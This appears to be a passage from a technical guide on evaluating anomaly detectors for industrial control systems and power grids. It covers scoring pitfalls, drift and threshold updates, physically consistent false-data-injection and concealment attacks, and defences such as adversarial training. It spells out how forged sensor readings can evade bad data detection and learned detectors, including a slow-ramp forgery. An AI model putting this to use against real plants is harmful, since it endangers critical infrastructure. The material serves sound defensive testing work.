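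The base-rate calculation is less discouraging if we count events. If a detector raises one false alarm a week and catches the year's only attack, one alarm in 53 is real. But if each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, the false alarms take only 13 hours of work a year. Three false alarms a day would take about 270 hours a year, and operators would probably stop checking carefully long before the attack.

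### Delay

Detection delay is the time from the start of an attack to the first alarm. Researchers usually average it over the attacks the detector caught. This can be misleading, because a detector that misses all the slow attacks may have a shorter average delay than one that catches them after an hour.

A detection deadline, which the engineer can work out from the process, avoids this problem. If a tank would overflow 25 minutes after an attack begins and the operator needs ten minutes to respond, an alarm is useful only in the first 15 minutes. The test should count any later detection as a miss. A different attack on the same plant may have a deadline of hours, so a single deadline for a whole dataset is only approximate.

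### Point adjustment

Many published scores are much too high because of a scoring rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags any reading during an attack, researchers count every reading in that attack as detected before calculating F1. The reasoning is sensible, since one alert during an attack may be enough for operators to react, but the rule inflates the number of correct detections without changing the number of false alarms.

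In a hypothetical 1,000-second recording, one attack lasts 100 seconds. A program flags ten seconds at random, and one of them falls within the attack.

| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Attack seconds counted as detected | 1 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Normal seconds flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Precision | 10% | 92% |
| Detection rate | 1% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The program scores 0.96 without using any information about the plant. Its score depends a little on chance, because flagging 1% of seconds at random gives a 63% chance of hitting a 100-second attack at least once, but a hit is practically certain for an attack that lasts an hour.

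Kim, Choi and colleagues demonstrated the problem on SWaT in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021). Random anomaly scores had an F1 of 0.216 without adjustment, the same as an alarm that never switches off, and 0.969 with adjustment. An adjusted F1 of 0.95 on SWaT is therefore no evidence that a detector works.

The effect on real detectors can also be large. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which adjustment raises the F1 of the same predictions from 0.32 to 0.85. Older results are worth checking for the phrase "point adjustment" before comparing them with newer ones.

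### What researchers use instead

Several replacements for point adjustment keep the idea that an operator needs only one good warning. Kim and colleagues proposed counting every point in an attack as detected only if the detector flags at least K% of them. Others count an attack as detected only if the detector flags it within its first k time steps. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) also counts each attack once, however long it lasts.

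*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends the composite F-score when one warning per attack is enough. The score combines the share of attacks caught with the ordinary precision of individual readings. In the 1,000-second example, the random program catches the one attack but has a precision of 10%, so its composite score is 0.18 instead of 0.96.

Other measures avoid choosing a threshold. The most common is AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. AUC equals the chance that a random attack reading scores higher than a random normal one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate, and guessing gives an area roughly equal to the share of attack readings. VUS (volume under the surface) extends both curves by giving partial credit for flags just outside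 the labelled attack, since the labelled start and end times are often imprecise.

Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether detectors with no skill could still score well on these newer measures. Lyu compared random and other uninformative scores with the best of six real detectors on 250 time series. A single random attempt reached 90% of the best detector's result on only 11% of the series for affiliation F1, which gives credit for flags near an attack, and on 5% or less for the other measures.

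Random scores looked competitive more often when only the best of several attempts was reported. Under affiliation F1, they did so on a quarter of the series with the best of three attempts and on 98% with the best of 41. With 41 attempts, the figure was 60–64% for ROC-based measures and at most 8% for the main precision-recall measures. Researchers who train a model from many random starting points and publish only the best result benefit from the same effect.

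Lyu therefore recommends that researchers use measures based on precision and recall and state how many attempts they made. The TSB-AD benchmark also recommends VUS-PR, the precision-recall version of VUS. None of Lyu's datasets records attacks on a power grid or water plant, but the same reasoning applies there. When attacks are rare, random flags have very low precision, and repeated attempts usually can't raise it much.

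VUS still needs some care. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that widening the zone of partial credit can raise a score by chance alone, and proposes subtracting what a random detector would get:

adjusted score = (score − random score) / (perfect score − random score)

If random flags score 0.6 and a detector scores 0.7 out of a possible 1, the adjusted score is 0.25.

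A precision-recall score, like F1, depends on the share of attacks in the test data, so it is useful for comparing detectors on one dataset but doesn't predict precision in a plant. AUC doesn't depend on that share, but it averages over thresholds that no operator would choose, which can hide a large drop in detection. For example, Shi and colleagues trained an addition to GDN that reduced its prediction error on normal HAI data by 27%. AUC barely changed, from 0.890 to 0.888, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% the detection rate fell from 67% to 50%.

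### Detection within a fixed alarm budget

Blakely's study is one of the few that compare detectors at a realistic false-alarm rate on both simulated and real plant data. It tests 11 detectors on data from a simulated chemical process and a real sodium test loop with 143 recorded channels. Blakely edited normal recordings from both to imitate attacks such as a drifting sensor or small, plausible changes to a setpoint. The results here are for attacks of moderate severity at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

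On the simulator, the best of the classical methods, such as PCA, flagged essentially every altered reading for six of the seven attacks. The better of two neural networks flagged at least 89% of altered readings for two of the attacks. On the real plant, the neural networks never flagged more than 12% for any attack. The best classical method still flagged essentially every altered reading for seven of nine attacks, but its rate for an artificial oscillation in flow fell from 100% to 6%. No method detected a replay of old readings on either system.

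A simulator was therefore a poor guide to how much a detector would catch, but a somewhat better guide to which detector to prefer. About 22% of detector pairs ranked in the opposite order on the two plants. Simulation itself may not have caused the difference, because the two plants also run different processes. The test periods were also part of the training data, which rules out any effect of drift and may have favoured some detectors over others.

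### When normal operation changes

Drift can make a threshold wrong even if it was correct when the engineer set it. Shi and colleagues set thresholds on normal SWaT training data. Four neural-network detectors then flagged 78–80% of later normal readings instead of the intended 1%, while the equation-based GeCo flagged 1.3%.

To compare such different detectors, the researchers converted each one's errors into a single number:

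e = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

Here r contains the errors at one moment, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the errors on normal training data. An error counts for more if the detector usually predicts that sensor well. If r contains p errors and normal operation has not changed, e averages p/2.

This suggests a way to check for drift without labelled attacks. The researchers took the median of e for each hour, then divided the median of those hourly values by p/2. If the ratio was below 3, they kept the original μ and Σ. If it was above 10, they considered recalculating them from recent data. On SWaT, the ratio was about 8,700 for GDN and 0.18 for GeCo. Across the 15 combinations of five detectors and three datasets (SWaT, WADI and HAI), seven ratios were above 10 and eight were below 3.

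They then compared three policies by their average AUC over the 15 combinations:

| Policy | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Never update | 0.751 |
| Update every combination | 0.759 |
| Update only where the check recommends it | 0.809 |

Constant updating barely changed average performance because its gains and losses nearly cancelled out. It raised the AUC of three detectors on WADI by 0.20 to 0.34 but worsened every combination that the check had passed, and most of the benefit came from not updating those combinations.

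AUC doesn't measure how often a detector raises alarms at a particular threshold. The next table gives the share of attack readings, then the share of normal readings, that each detector flagged on SWaT. A "recent" threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores in a 12-hour window ending an hour before the current reading.

| Detector | Original threshold | Recent threshold only | Recent threshold, with μ and Σ updated |
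|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 93%, 80% | 16%, 10% | 35%, 1.3% |
| FuSAGNet | 95%, 79% | 20%, 2.0% | 71%, 1.4% |
| TranAD | 93%, 78% | 1%, 2.2% | 7%, 2.1% |
| NSIBF | 94%, 80% | 71%, 3.3% | 40%, 4.7% |
| GeCo | 69%, 1.3% | 16%, 0.7% | 5%, 1.2% |

The high detection rates in the first column mean little because those four detectors were in alarm most of the time. NSIBF mainly needed a new threshold. FuSAGNet also needed a new description of its errors during normal operation. TranAD still performed poorly after every change the researchers tried. GeCo already worked, and updating it removed most of its ability to detect attacks.

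### Updating can teach the detector to accept an attack

Much of this damage comes from the ten-hour SWaT attack. After several hours, most of the 12-hour window consists of attack readings, so the update treats the attack as normal and the alarms stop. Without updating, the detector would flag ordinary operation after every lasting change in the plant. An engineer has to accept some risk of missing long attacks to reduce these false alarms, or the reverse.

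Shi and colleagues tried to protect the updates with a guard. If more than 20% of the past hour's readings exceeded the recent threshold, the program skipped the next update of μ and Σ, for up to 24 hours in a row. For FuSAGNet on SWaT, AUC was 0.920 with guarded updates, compared with 0.848 without updates and 0.709 with unguarded ones. For TranAD and GeCo, the guard made no difference. The guard relies on the detector's own alarms, so it can't protect against an attack that raises few of them.

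The check for drift has similar weaknesses. A long attack also raises e, so a high value doesn't prove that the change is harmless. The researchers calculated e from the whole test recording, including data an operator would not yet have had. They also used GDN's results to choose the limits of 3 and 10. Even without GDN, selective updating had the highest average AUC, at 0.805, compared with 0.759 for never updating and 0.747 for always updating. The check was much less reliable on short runs of a distillation plant. It recommended updating for 17 recordings, but updating improved the results for only 5 and worsened them for 8.

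An attacker can avoid detection by falsifying a reading slowly. Suppose a simple detector compares a tank's level reading with its average over the same 12-hour window and raises an alarm if they differ by more than 50 millimetres. The middle of the window is seven hours in the past, so if the true level is constant and the attacker raises the reading by 5 millimetres an hour, the difference never exceeds 35 millimetres. The detector raises no alarm, even after ten days, when the reading is 1.2 metres too high.

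The engineer can close this gap by keeping the original average as a second reference. The detector can still follow small changes automatically, but a person must measure the tank by hand before approving any total change from the original average of more than, say, 50 millimetres. In this example the forger would reach that limit after ten hours.

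## Testing the detector against forged readings that obey the physics

Most of the attacks described so far were not designed to evade the detector. A robustness test measures how well a detector catches an intruder who adapts the forged readings to avoid detection. Vision researchers routinely run such tests by generating adversarial examples and reporting how often the model misclassifies them. The same procedure gives misleading results for a plant, because physical checks would catch many of the altered readings and others would do no damage.

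### An image-style change in the three-bus loop

In the three-bus loop, the true flows are z12 = 0.3, z13 = 0.5 and z23 = 0.2, which satisfy z12 + z23 = z13. Suppose a tester adds 0.3 to all three readings, like brightening every pixel in an image. Now z12 + z23 is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, but z13 is 0.8. This is the same 0.3 mismatch that set off the alarm when z12 alone was raised by 0.3, so bad data detection catches this forgery too, even if the learned model misses it.

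The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on image classifiers, moves every pixel up or down by the same amount ε, in whichever direction increases the model's error. In the loop, three equal steps can't cancel out, so they always leave a mismatch of ε or 3ε, whichever readings are raised or lowered. The residual test usually misses a mismatch below about 0.22, so very small steps would usually go undetected, but they would also barely change the operator's picture of the grid.

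A fair test should therefore use only consistent changes. In the loop these have the form (c1 − c2, c1, c2), where c1 and c2 are the false shifts in the two angles. If the intruder controls only the meters for z12 and z23, c1 must be zero, which leaves only changes of the form (t, 0, −t) for a single number t. The tester can try a range of values of t and record the detector's score for each. A large grid allows too many combinations for this, so researchers use optimisation to search for the worst ones.

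### The constrained problem

Li and colleagues wrote this search as a constrained optimisation problem. For readings z and a detector f, it is

maximise over δ: L(f(z + δ), y)

subject to:

- δ_i = 0 for every sensor i that the intruder doesn't control
- Φδ = 0

Here δ is the change to the readings, y is the correct label ("attack") and L is the loss. Each row of Φ is one balance rule. For the loop, Φ has the single row (1, −1, 1), so Φδ = 0 means the changes to z12 and z23 must add up to the change to z13. Some rules are inequalities, which only limit how far the readings can move. In the SWaT water plant, for example, one flow can't exceed another. The intruder must also find δ within one sampling period.

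Φ should include the rules that connect the compromised sensors to the other sensors. Li and colleagues' general formula includes only the rules among the compromised sensors, although their grid experiment used the full set. An intruder who controls a single meter in the loop has no rule to satisfy under that formula, but a forged reading would still break the loop rule and expose them.

The formula also lacks a condition on harm. Without one, a tester could "defeat" the detector by shrinking a forgery almost to nothing, at which point "normal" is a reasonable answer. Zhang and colleagues require an attack to have a physical impact, which suggests adding

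harm(z + δ) ≥ h

where h is the smallest effect that the operator would care about. In false data injection, the false readings cause the harm because people or controllers act on them. The tester might measure it as the error in the estimated flow on an important line, in megawatts. In a concealment attack, the intruder is already misusing a pump or valve and forges readings to hide it, so the relevant measure may be whether a tank overflows before anyone notices.

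Together, these conditions replace the requirement in computer vision that the change be too small to see. A forgery can be very large if it passes the physical checks, like the 150 MW error that raised no bad-data alarm in the control-room software Teixeira and colleagues tested.

The test suite in *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (2026) applies this approach to the full AC model. It searches for the forgery that shifts voltages and angles as far as possible within one zone of the grid. The power at each bus in the zone can change only within set bounds, and nothing outside the zone can change. A stricter version also requires the residuals to stay close to their usual pattern. This kind of search estimates how wrong the operator's screen could be without triggering an alarm, which is more useful to an operator than knowing the smallest change that fools the model.

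### Writing the threat model

A threat model states what the tester assumes about the intruder. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) distinguish the sensors an intruder can read from those they can alter. Someone who taps the control centre's network may be able to see every reading but forge only those from one poorly protected substation. An intruder who has broken into only that substation can neither see nor forge readings from elsewhere.

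The table gives two examples, one for a worst-case test and one for a more limited intruder.

| Assumption | Worst case | Limited intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors they can read | All | Those connected to one field controller |
| Sensors they can alter | The most useful ones for the attack | The same controller's sensors |
| Knowledge of the detector | Design, parameters and threshold | General type only |
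| Knowledge of the grid or plant | All balance rules and the present state | Rules learned by watching the compromised sensors |
| Past readings | All the training data | Some recorded or published data |
| Queries to the live detector | Unlimited | None |
| Time for each forgery | Unlimited | One sampling period |

The sensors in the "alter" row should come from the plant's network diagram. Sensors that share a controller or a communication link are likely to be compromised together, so they make a more realistic set than sensors picked at random.

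Tests of image classifiers often let the tester submit unlimited altered pictures and watch how the answer changes. An intruder in a plant can rarely do this. Erba and colleagues rule it out for their less knowledgeable attacker because every attempt could raise the alarm. If a detector catches 60% of attempts and the outcomes are independent, the chance of making ten attempts without an alarm is 0.4^10, or about 0.01%. Querying is also slow. With one reading every 4 seconds, 10,000 queries would take 11 hours. The intruder also may not see the answers, which appear on a screen in the control room.

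An intruder can train a substitute model on past readings and query it as often as they like without anyone noticing. A realistic test should allow unlimited queries to a substitute but few or none to the live detector. The defender should still run the worst-case test, which assumes unlimited access to the detector itself, because it takes little effort and someone might steal a copy of the model.

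### The same method on pictures and on grid data

Zografopoulos and colleagues reproduce a direct comparison of the fast gradient sign method on an image classifier and on a detector of false data injection. For the images, they track structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look. As the change to the image grows, the attack's success rate rises quickly while the similarity falls only slightly, so the attack can fool the classifier without visibly spoiling the image.

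On the grid data, the success rate stays low while the residual climbs steadily past the bad-data threshold.

This result is good evidence against testing a grid detector with an unmodified image attack, but the physical check explains only part of it. The attack already had a low success rate against the learned detector before the residual reached the threshold, so this detector was also harder to fool with this method. The fast gradient sign method is a simple, single-step attack. Zografopoulos and colleagues report that a stronger image attack, adapted to respect the grid's physics, can evade both the learned detector and bad data detection.

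### Constrained forgeries on a grid and a water plant

Li and colleagues tested their constrained attack on a simulated 39-bus grid with a flow meter on each of its 46 lines. The grid has 38 unknown voltage angles under the DC model, so the 46 readings provide 46 − 38 = 8 independent consistency checks. An attacker who controls any ten meters can therefore forge consistent readings in at least 10 − 8 = 2 independent ways. The defender's neural network was 98.3% accurate on ordinary test data.

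They ran a similar test on flow readings from SWaT, using the three flow rules described earlier. The SWaT detector was 97.2% accurate. The table shows the share of forged readings that each detector still caught. The three figures in each cell are for 10, 13 and 15 altered meters on the grid, and for 2, 5 and 7 altered sensors at the water plant.

| What the intruder knows | Grid | SWaT |
|---|---|---|
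| All readings and the detector | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| All readings, but not the detector | 21%, 49%, 30% | 0%, 53%, 89% |
| Only the altered sensors, plus the detector | 0%, 5%, 8% | 1%, 1%, 1% |
| Only the altered sensors, and not the detector | 14%, 4%, 28% | 1%, 2%, 1% |

The last row describes the most realistic case, and detection there is still very poor. Surprisingly, intruders without access to the detector usually did better when they couldn't see the other sensors. Their search then had to find a change that worked against the substitute model for many possible values of the unseen readings. Such a change probably depends less on the substitute's quirks, so it is more likely to work against the real detector too. Testers therefore can't assume that an intruder who knows more is always more dangerous, and should run each threat model separately.

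The intruder in the last row took an average of 0.13 to 0.21 seconds to find a forgery on the grid. That is fast enough for SCADA polling but too slow for a PMU that reports 30 times a second, or every 0.033 seconds. A faster computer might close the gap, so relying on the time limit for protection would be unwise.

The results for the water plant are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. Li and colleagues made their "anomalies" by adding random noise to normal SWaT readings, so the test shows that an intruder could disguise noisy readings, not that they could hide any of the dataset's 36 attacks. The flow rules also left out the tanks, whose levels would have given the plant another check. The constrained forgeries at SWaT were only about a tenth as large as those of an unconstrained attack, while on the grid they ranged from about half as large to slightly larger.

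### Hiding an attack that is already under way

Erba and colleagues studied concealment on the WADI testbed and on a simulated town water network based on the BATADAL dataset. Their main target was an autoencoder trained on normal operation. Without concealment, the autoencoder caught 60% of the attack readings in the town network and 68% in WADI, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in each.

They compared three ways of hiding an attack. Replay repeats readings from the same time on an earlier day. The "search" attacker knows the detector completely and adjusts the readings until the detector's error falls below the threshold. The "learned" attacker knows only the general type of detector and trains a neural network on normal readings to make abnormal ones look normal. The table gives the detection rate after each method of concealment.

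| Sensors altered | Replay | Search | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town network, all 43 | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| Town network, 25 | 94% | 16% | 37% |
| Town network, 4 | 68% | 35% | 49% |
| Town network, one controller's | 36% | 34% | 34% |
| WADI, all 82 | 7% | 7% | 31% |
| WADI, 30 | 89% | 7% | 45% |
| WADI, 4 | 44% | 12% | 27% |
| WADI, one controller's | 64% | 12% | 36% |

Replaying old readings from every sensor hides an attack very well, because the old readings agree with each other. Replaying only 25 of the town's 43 sensors makes the attack much easier to detect than leaving the readings unaltered, because the old tank levels don't fit the current flows. In WADI, however, replaying 70 of the 82 sensors (85%) reduced detection from 68% to 55%, and replaying just four reduced it to 44%. These figures, from Erba and colleagues, don't fully support their conclusion that replay fails unless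 the intruder controls at least 95% of the sensors.

Altering four of WADI's 82 sensors cut the detection rate from 0.68 to 0.12, but this intruder knew the detector's parameters and threshold. For each attack, the researchers also picked the four sensors that an intruder with full access had altered most often. A real intruder is unlikely to have access to such a well-suited set for every attack.

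Limiting the intruder to one controller removes that advantage, but the search still reduced detection to 12%. A learned attack that could read and alter only that controller's sensors reduced it to 45% in WADI and 39% in the town network. These are probably the most realistic figures in the study, and they mean that an attacker who had never seen the detector could prevent about a third of its detections.

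The learned attack also worked against other detectors. When it altered all 43 sensors in the town network, the detection rate of an LSTM fell from 63% to 12%, and that of a convolutional neural network fell from 67% to 18%. Keeping the detector's design secret would therefore have helped very little. The attacker also needed little data. With a quarter of the normal recordings, the attack on the autoencoder was nearly as effective as with all of them in the town network, and slightly more effective in WADI.

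Erba and colleagues then ran the detector live on the WADI testbed and manipulated the process in five ways. The detector caught four of the manipulations when they were not concealed, but none when forged readings hid them. The test shows that the calculations are fast enough for a running plant, but it was small, assumed control of every monitored sensor and simulated the forging instead of breaking into the network. In the earlier tests on recorded WADI data, the search took 0.60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.41, so with one reading a second it would probably have missed some deadlines.

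These tests had no separate physical check in front of the autoencoder. When Li and colleagues tried the learned method on their 39-bus grid, it fooled the detector every time. But over 90% of its forgeries broke the grid's physical rules, so bad data detection would have removed them. A neural network that has learned what normal readings look like can still get the balances slightly wrong. The method was designed for water systems, so the grid may not have been a fair test, but it did even worse at SWaT, where the detector caught at least 85% of its forgeries.

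### When the important sensor is protected

An operator might protect only the most important sensors. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (Xaviar and Ardakanian, 2025) tests two detectors against an intruder who can't alter the sensor of interest but can alter five others. The detectors are the forecasting network GDN and a newer version called TopoGDN.

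| Dataset and detector | F1 without attack | Five sensors randomised | Five sensors altered by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, GDN | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| SWaT, TopoGDN | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| WADI, GDN | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| WADI, TopoGDN | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Across these two datasets and a third from air-quality sensors, F1 fell by an average of 0.50 for GDN and 0.36 for TopoGDN. The paper gives these drops as percentages, but they are differences in score. Random values from five randomly chosen sensors caused more than half of GDN's drop in both water datasets, so much of that drop doesn't require a designed attack. TopoGDN withstood random values much better, so its results are better evidence of the designed attack's effect.

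The test used an image-style limit, allowing each reading to change by up to 10% of its range, and didn't require the forged readings to satisfy physical balances. A tank sensor with a range of 1,000 millimetres could therefore be changed by 100 millimetres. If the level normally rises by 10 millimetres a minute, a tank balance would expose a sudden jump of that size. The intruder could also query the detector and see every sensor's readings before sending their own. F1 counts false alarms as well as missed attacks, so the scores don't measure how many real anomalies the intruder hid.

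The study shows that protecting one sensor isn't enough if the detector judges its readings by those of neighbouring sensors, but it doesn't establish how often the attack would succeed in a plant that also checks its balances.

### How much protection the physics gives

These results suggest that physical laws make attacks copied from computer vision largely ineffective against a grid with bad data detection, but forgeries designed to obey those laws still defeated learned detectors in simulation. Bad data detection removes the physically inconsistent forgeries, so the learned detector has to catch the rest, which are the ones a capable intruder would send.

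Xiao and Weng (2026) argue in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* that residual-based detectors may fail whenever forged readings stay within the set that the AC power flow equations allow. The limit comes from the shape of that set, so a better residual test can't remove it, and it applies even if the forger has no detailed model of the grid.

The physics does make evasion harder. Chen and colleagues study an intruder who starts with a consistent forgery and then adjusts it to fool a neural network, without tampering with any more sensors. The adjustment can change only the parts of the state that the original forgery falsified. In the loop, a forger who has falsified only the angle at bus 2 can change the size of the forgery but not its shape. If the detector catches a false shift of 0.3 but misses 0.2, the forger has to reduce the shift to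 0.2 and lose a third of the intended effect.

A large grid leaves more room to disguise a forgery, but the trade-off between disguise and effect remains. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe a measure called the change of attack intensity, which is close to one if the adjusted forgery keeps its original effect. In existing studies, attacks that evade detection more often tend to score lower. A success rate alone can exaggerate the danger, because some forgeries that evade detection may have little effect left.

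On balance, results from attacks constrained to obey the physics deserve more weight when judging a learned detector, because a serious intruder has good reason to forge readings that way. However, these results come from simulations and small testbeds, and the highest attack success rates usually depend on assuming that the intruder knows a great deal.

### Running a fair test

The tester should run every forged reading through the plant's physical checks before giving it to the learned detector. Suppose 900 of 1,000 forgeries fail those checks and the learned detector catches 40 of the remaining 100. An intruder who knows the balance rules would discard the 900 beforehand, so the relevant detection rate is 40%, not the 94% that the checks and the detector catch together.

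The physical checks also need a realistic threshold. In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026), the standard bad-data test raised false alarms on 22% of normal readings when the noise was correlated between meters, a rate no operator would tolerate for long. A check this strict would also reject many forgeries that a usable check would let through, making the evaluation too easy for the learned detector.

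Forged readings should contain as much noise as genuine ones. The same work found that forgeries generated by neural networks tend to fit the physical model too well. A test that flags residuals for being either too large or too small caught 70–88% of such forgeries on a 14-bus grid, with a false-alarm rate of 4–6%. This helps defenders, but if a tester forgets to add noise, the detector may score well only because the forgeries are too clean, and an intruder who adds noise would then get past it.

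The forgeries should also make sense over time. A set of readings may balance and still be impossible a second after the previous set, for example because a tank can't empty that fast. The tester should forge whole sequences, starting before the attack has any visible effect, and give the detector the same history it would have in use. The tester should also set the alarm threshold using normal data and keep it fixed, so that accepting more false alarms can't hide a drop in detection.

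The most useful result is a detection rate for each level of harm, reported separately for each threat model. For example, a detector might catch 20% of forgeries that misstate a line's flow by 10 MW, 70% of those that misstate it by 50 MW, and 99% at 150 MW. An engineer who knows how close that line runs to its limit can then decide whether missing 30% of the 50 MW forgeries is acceptable.

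## What happens when defences from image classification are applied

Learned detectors can miss well-built forgeries, so researchers have tried three of the defences used in computer vision on grid data. Defensive distillation makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data. Screening uses a second network to look for adversarial examples before they reach the detector. Each defence relies on an assumption about images that may not hold for a grid.

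### The 118-bus experiment

The main comparison comes from a 2021 study by Li and colleagues, which used a simulated 118-bus grid with 186 flow readings. They generated 30,000 sets of readings with the DC model and forged half of the sets by altering 70 to 100 randomly chosen meters in each. Every forgery took the consistent form a = Hc, so bad data detection would miss it. The forgeries used to test the detector were small, totalling about 5% of the genuine readings on average, because larger ones are easier for a network to recognise.

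A small neural network trained on these data was 98.9% accurate on held-out readings. The researchers then assumed an intruder who knows both H and the network completely. Starting from an ordinary forgery, the intruder adds a further change in small steps:

1. Calculate the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each reading on the network's error.
2. Set it to zero for the meters outside the intruder's control.
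3. Adjust the remaining entries so that they obey the grid's balance rules.
4. Scale the result so that its largest entry equals a fixed step size, and add it to the readings.
5. Repeat until the network answers "normal" or the number of steps reaches a limit.

The table shows the share of these adapted forgeries that each network still detected. The ranges cover three step sizes for the undefended and adversarially trained networks, and eight settings for the distilled ones.

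| Meters altered | Undefended | Distilled | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.9–3.9% | 1.0–38.9% | 5.9–15% |
| 80 | 10.9–18.9% | 5.9–57.9% | 43.1–47.2% |
| 85 | 3.9–7.0% | 20.0–49.0% | 61.0–63.9% |
| 90 | 3.9–12.9% | 3.9–41.9% | 62.2–69.3% |

The table omits one distillation result for 85 meters. The paper gives it as 0.41%, which is impossible because it would be 4.1 of the 1,000 test forgeries. It is probably a misprint for 41%.

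The undefended network caught nearly every ordinary forgery but only 0.9% to 18.9% of the adapted ones. Distillation and adversarial training each helped in some cases, but neither came close to restoring the original performance.

### Defensive distillation

A classifier computes a score s for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ exp(s_j / T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. A higher temperature moves the probabilities closer together. To distil a detector, the designer trains one network at a high temperature, then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce the first one's probabilities instead of the labels "normal" and "attack". The designer sets the temperature back to 1 when the second network goes into use.

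Suppose the temperature is 20 and the first network gives a forgery a 90% probability of being an attack. To match this, the second network needs a gap of 20 × ln 9, or about 44, between its two scores. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 44 puts the probability within about 10⁻¹⁹ of certainty. Small changes to the readings then have almost no effect on the output, so the gradient is of little use to an attacker.

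Distillation suits images because an attacker has to keep the change small, and a person may notice if distillation forces a larger one. In a grid, nobody compares the forged readings with the originals, and an intruder who wants to mislead the operator may welcome a larger change. Li and colleagues make this argument, and their measurements support it. Distillation sometimes doubled the size of the change the intruder had to add, but the forgeries that got through were often larger too.

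The attack also cancels much of the protection. Step 4 divides the gradient by its largest entry, so even a tiny gradient produces a full-sized step. The attack stalls only if the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The stalled attack would then be counted as a detection, although an intruder could probably avoid this by using the scores instead of the probabilities. Some of the better results for distillation may have arisen this way. As Li and colleagues note, a stronger image attack had already defeated distillation in 2017.

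The results are also erratic. The highest detection rate, 57.9%, came at a temperature of 1, which doesn't soften the probabilities. The same network detected only 2.9% of the forgeries that used 75 meters. Chance differences between training runs may therefore explain much of the variation. A temperature of 50 gave the most consistent results, from 28.9% to 43.0%, but accuracy on ordinary data dropped sharply at higher temperatures.

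*Pseudo-Feature Padding* (Riya, Hoque and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly small benefits from distillation on simulated grids of 14, 30, 118 and 300 buses. Distilled networks caught 40.2–48.3% of adapted forgeries, compared with 30.4–40.0% for undefended ones. On the 118-bus grid, the gain was half a percentage point. There is little reason to use distillation to protect a grid detector.

### Adversarial training

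Ordinary training makes the network's error small on recorded examples. Adversarial training makes it small on the worst version of each example that an attacker could produce:

minimise over θ: Σ max over allowed δ of L(f_θ(z_i + δ), y_i)

Here δ is the attacker's change, and the rest is the loss from ordinary training. In practice, a program alternates between the two parts. At each training step, Li and colleagues attacked the current network, labelled the resulting readings as false, and added them to the next batch. They also made these readings obey the grid's balance rules, so the network trained on forgeries that would pass bad data detection.

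The changes that the formula allows are harder to define for a grid than for pictures. For pictures, researchers usually allow any change that alters each pixel by no more than a fixed amount. The same limit applies to every picture and to the attacker at test time. In a grid, the allowed changes depend on which meters the intruder controls and how the operator has connected the lines, and there is no natural limit on their size. As calculated earlier, there are about 10^54 ways to choose 80 of these 186 meters, so training can cover only a tiny fraction of them. The network has to generalise from that fraction, and the results suggest that it does so unevenly.

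With 85 or 90 altered meters, the detection rate rose to between 61% and 69%, a large improvement on the undefended network, but with 75 it stayed at 15% or below. This is odd, because altering fewer meters leaves less room to disguise a forgery. The study seems to use one random selection of meters for each test set, so the difference may depend on which meters were selected rather than how many. Testing many selections of each size would settle this.

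The forgeries that still got through were sometimes much larger. With 90 meters and the largest step size, the average length of a successful forgery, a measure of how much false data it adds, rose more than eightfold, from 178 to about 1,496. A forgery that large might imply flows that the lines can't carry, in which case a simple limit check would catch it. Without such a check, an adversarially trained detector could miss fewer attacks and still leave the operator with a less accurate picture of the grid.

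Adversarial training also somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary data, a drawback that Chen and colleagues mention too. In the 118-bus experiment, overall accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.5%. If the errors are evenly divided between genuine and forged readings, the false-alarm rate rises from 1.1% to 3.5%. A control room that polls its meters every four seconds would then get about 760 false alarms a day instead of 240. The operator would have to raise the threshold to make either detector usable, which would lose some of the improvement in detection.

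### Whether training is still too expensive

Li and colleagues also concluded that adversarial training is too slow to be practical for large power systems. It took about 650 seconds, compared with 10 for ordinary training, mostly because the program has to attack the neural network repeatedly and make every change obey the balance rules.

That conclusion was doubtful even then. The training took 650 seconds, less than 11 minutes, on a GTX 1070, a consumer graphics card from 2016. An operator who retrains a detector every few months would hardly notice. If a real grid had 20 times as many readings and the time grew with the square of that number, training would take about three days on the same card, which is inconvenient but possible.

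A program can also avoid some of the computation, because the balance rules for a forgery depend only on the wiring and on which meters the intruder controls. It can calculate the necessary adjustment once for each training example and reuse it every time it attacks the network.

In the newer comparison by Riya and colleagues, adversarial training took 35 seconds and ordinary training took 10. They don't name their hardware, but a faster computer would shorten both runs, so it can't by itself explain why the ratio fell from 65 to 3.5. The two studies probably used different attack settings, and fewer steps per attack would make adversarial training faster but perhaps less effective.

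Computing time could still matter for a grid whose operator often switches lines, because each new arrangement changes H and therefore the forgeries that pass bad data detection. But the designer can prepare models for common arrangements in advance. Deciding which attacks to include is much harder than finding the computing time.

### Where adversarial training has helped

The four-grid comparison by Riya and colleagues is the most direct evidence for adversarial training. The method raised the detection rate to between 58.7% and 64.4%, which is 20 to 28 percentage points higher than for the undefended networks. The gains were similar on the smallest and largest grids, which counts against the claim that the method fails on large systems.

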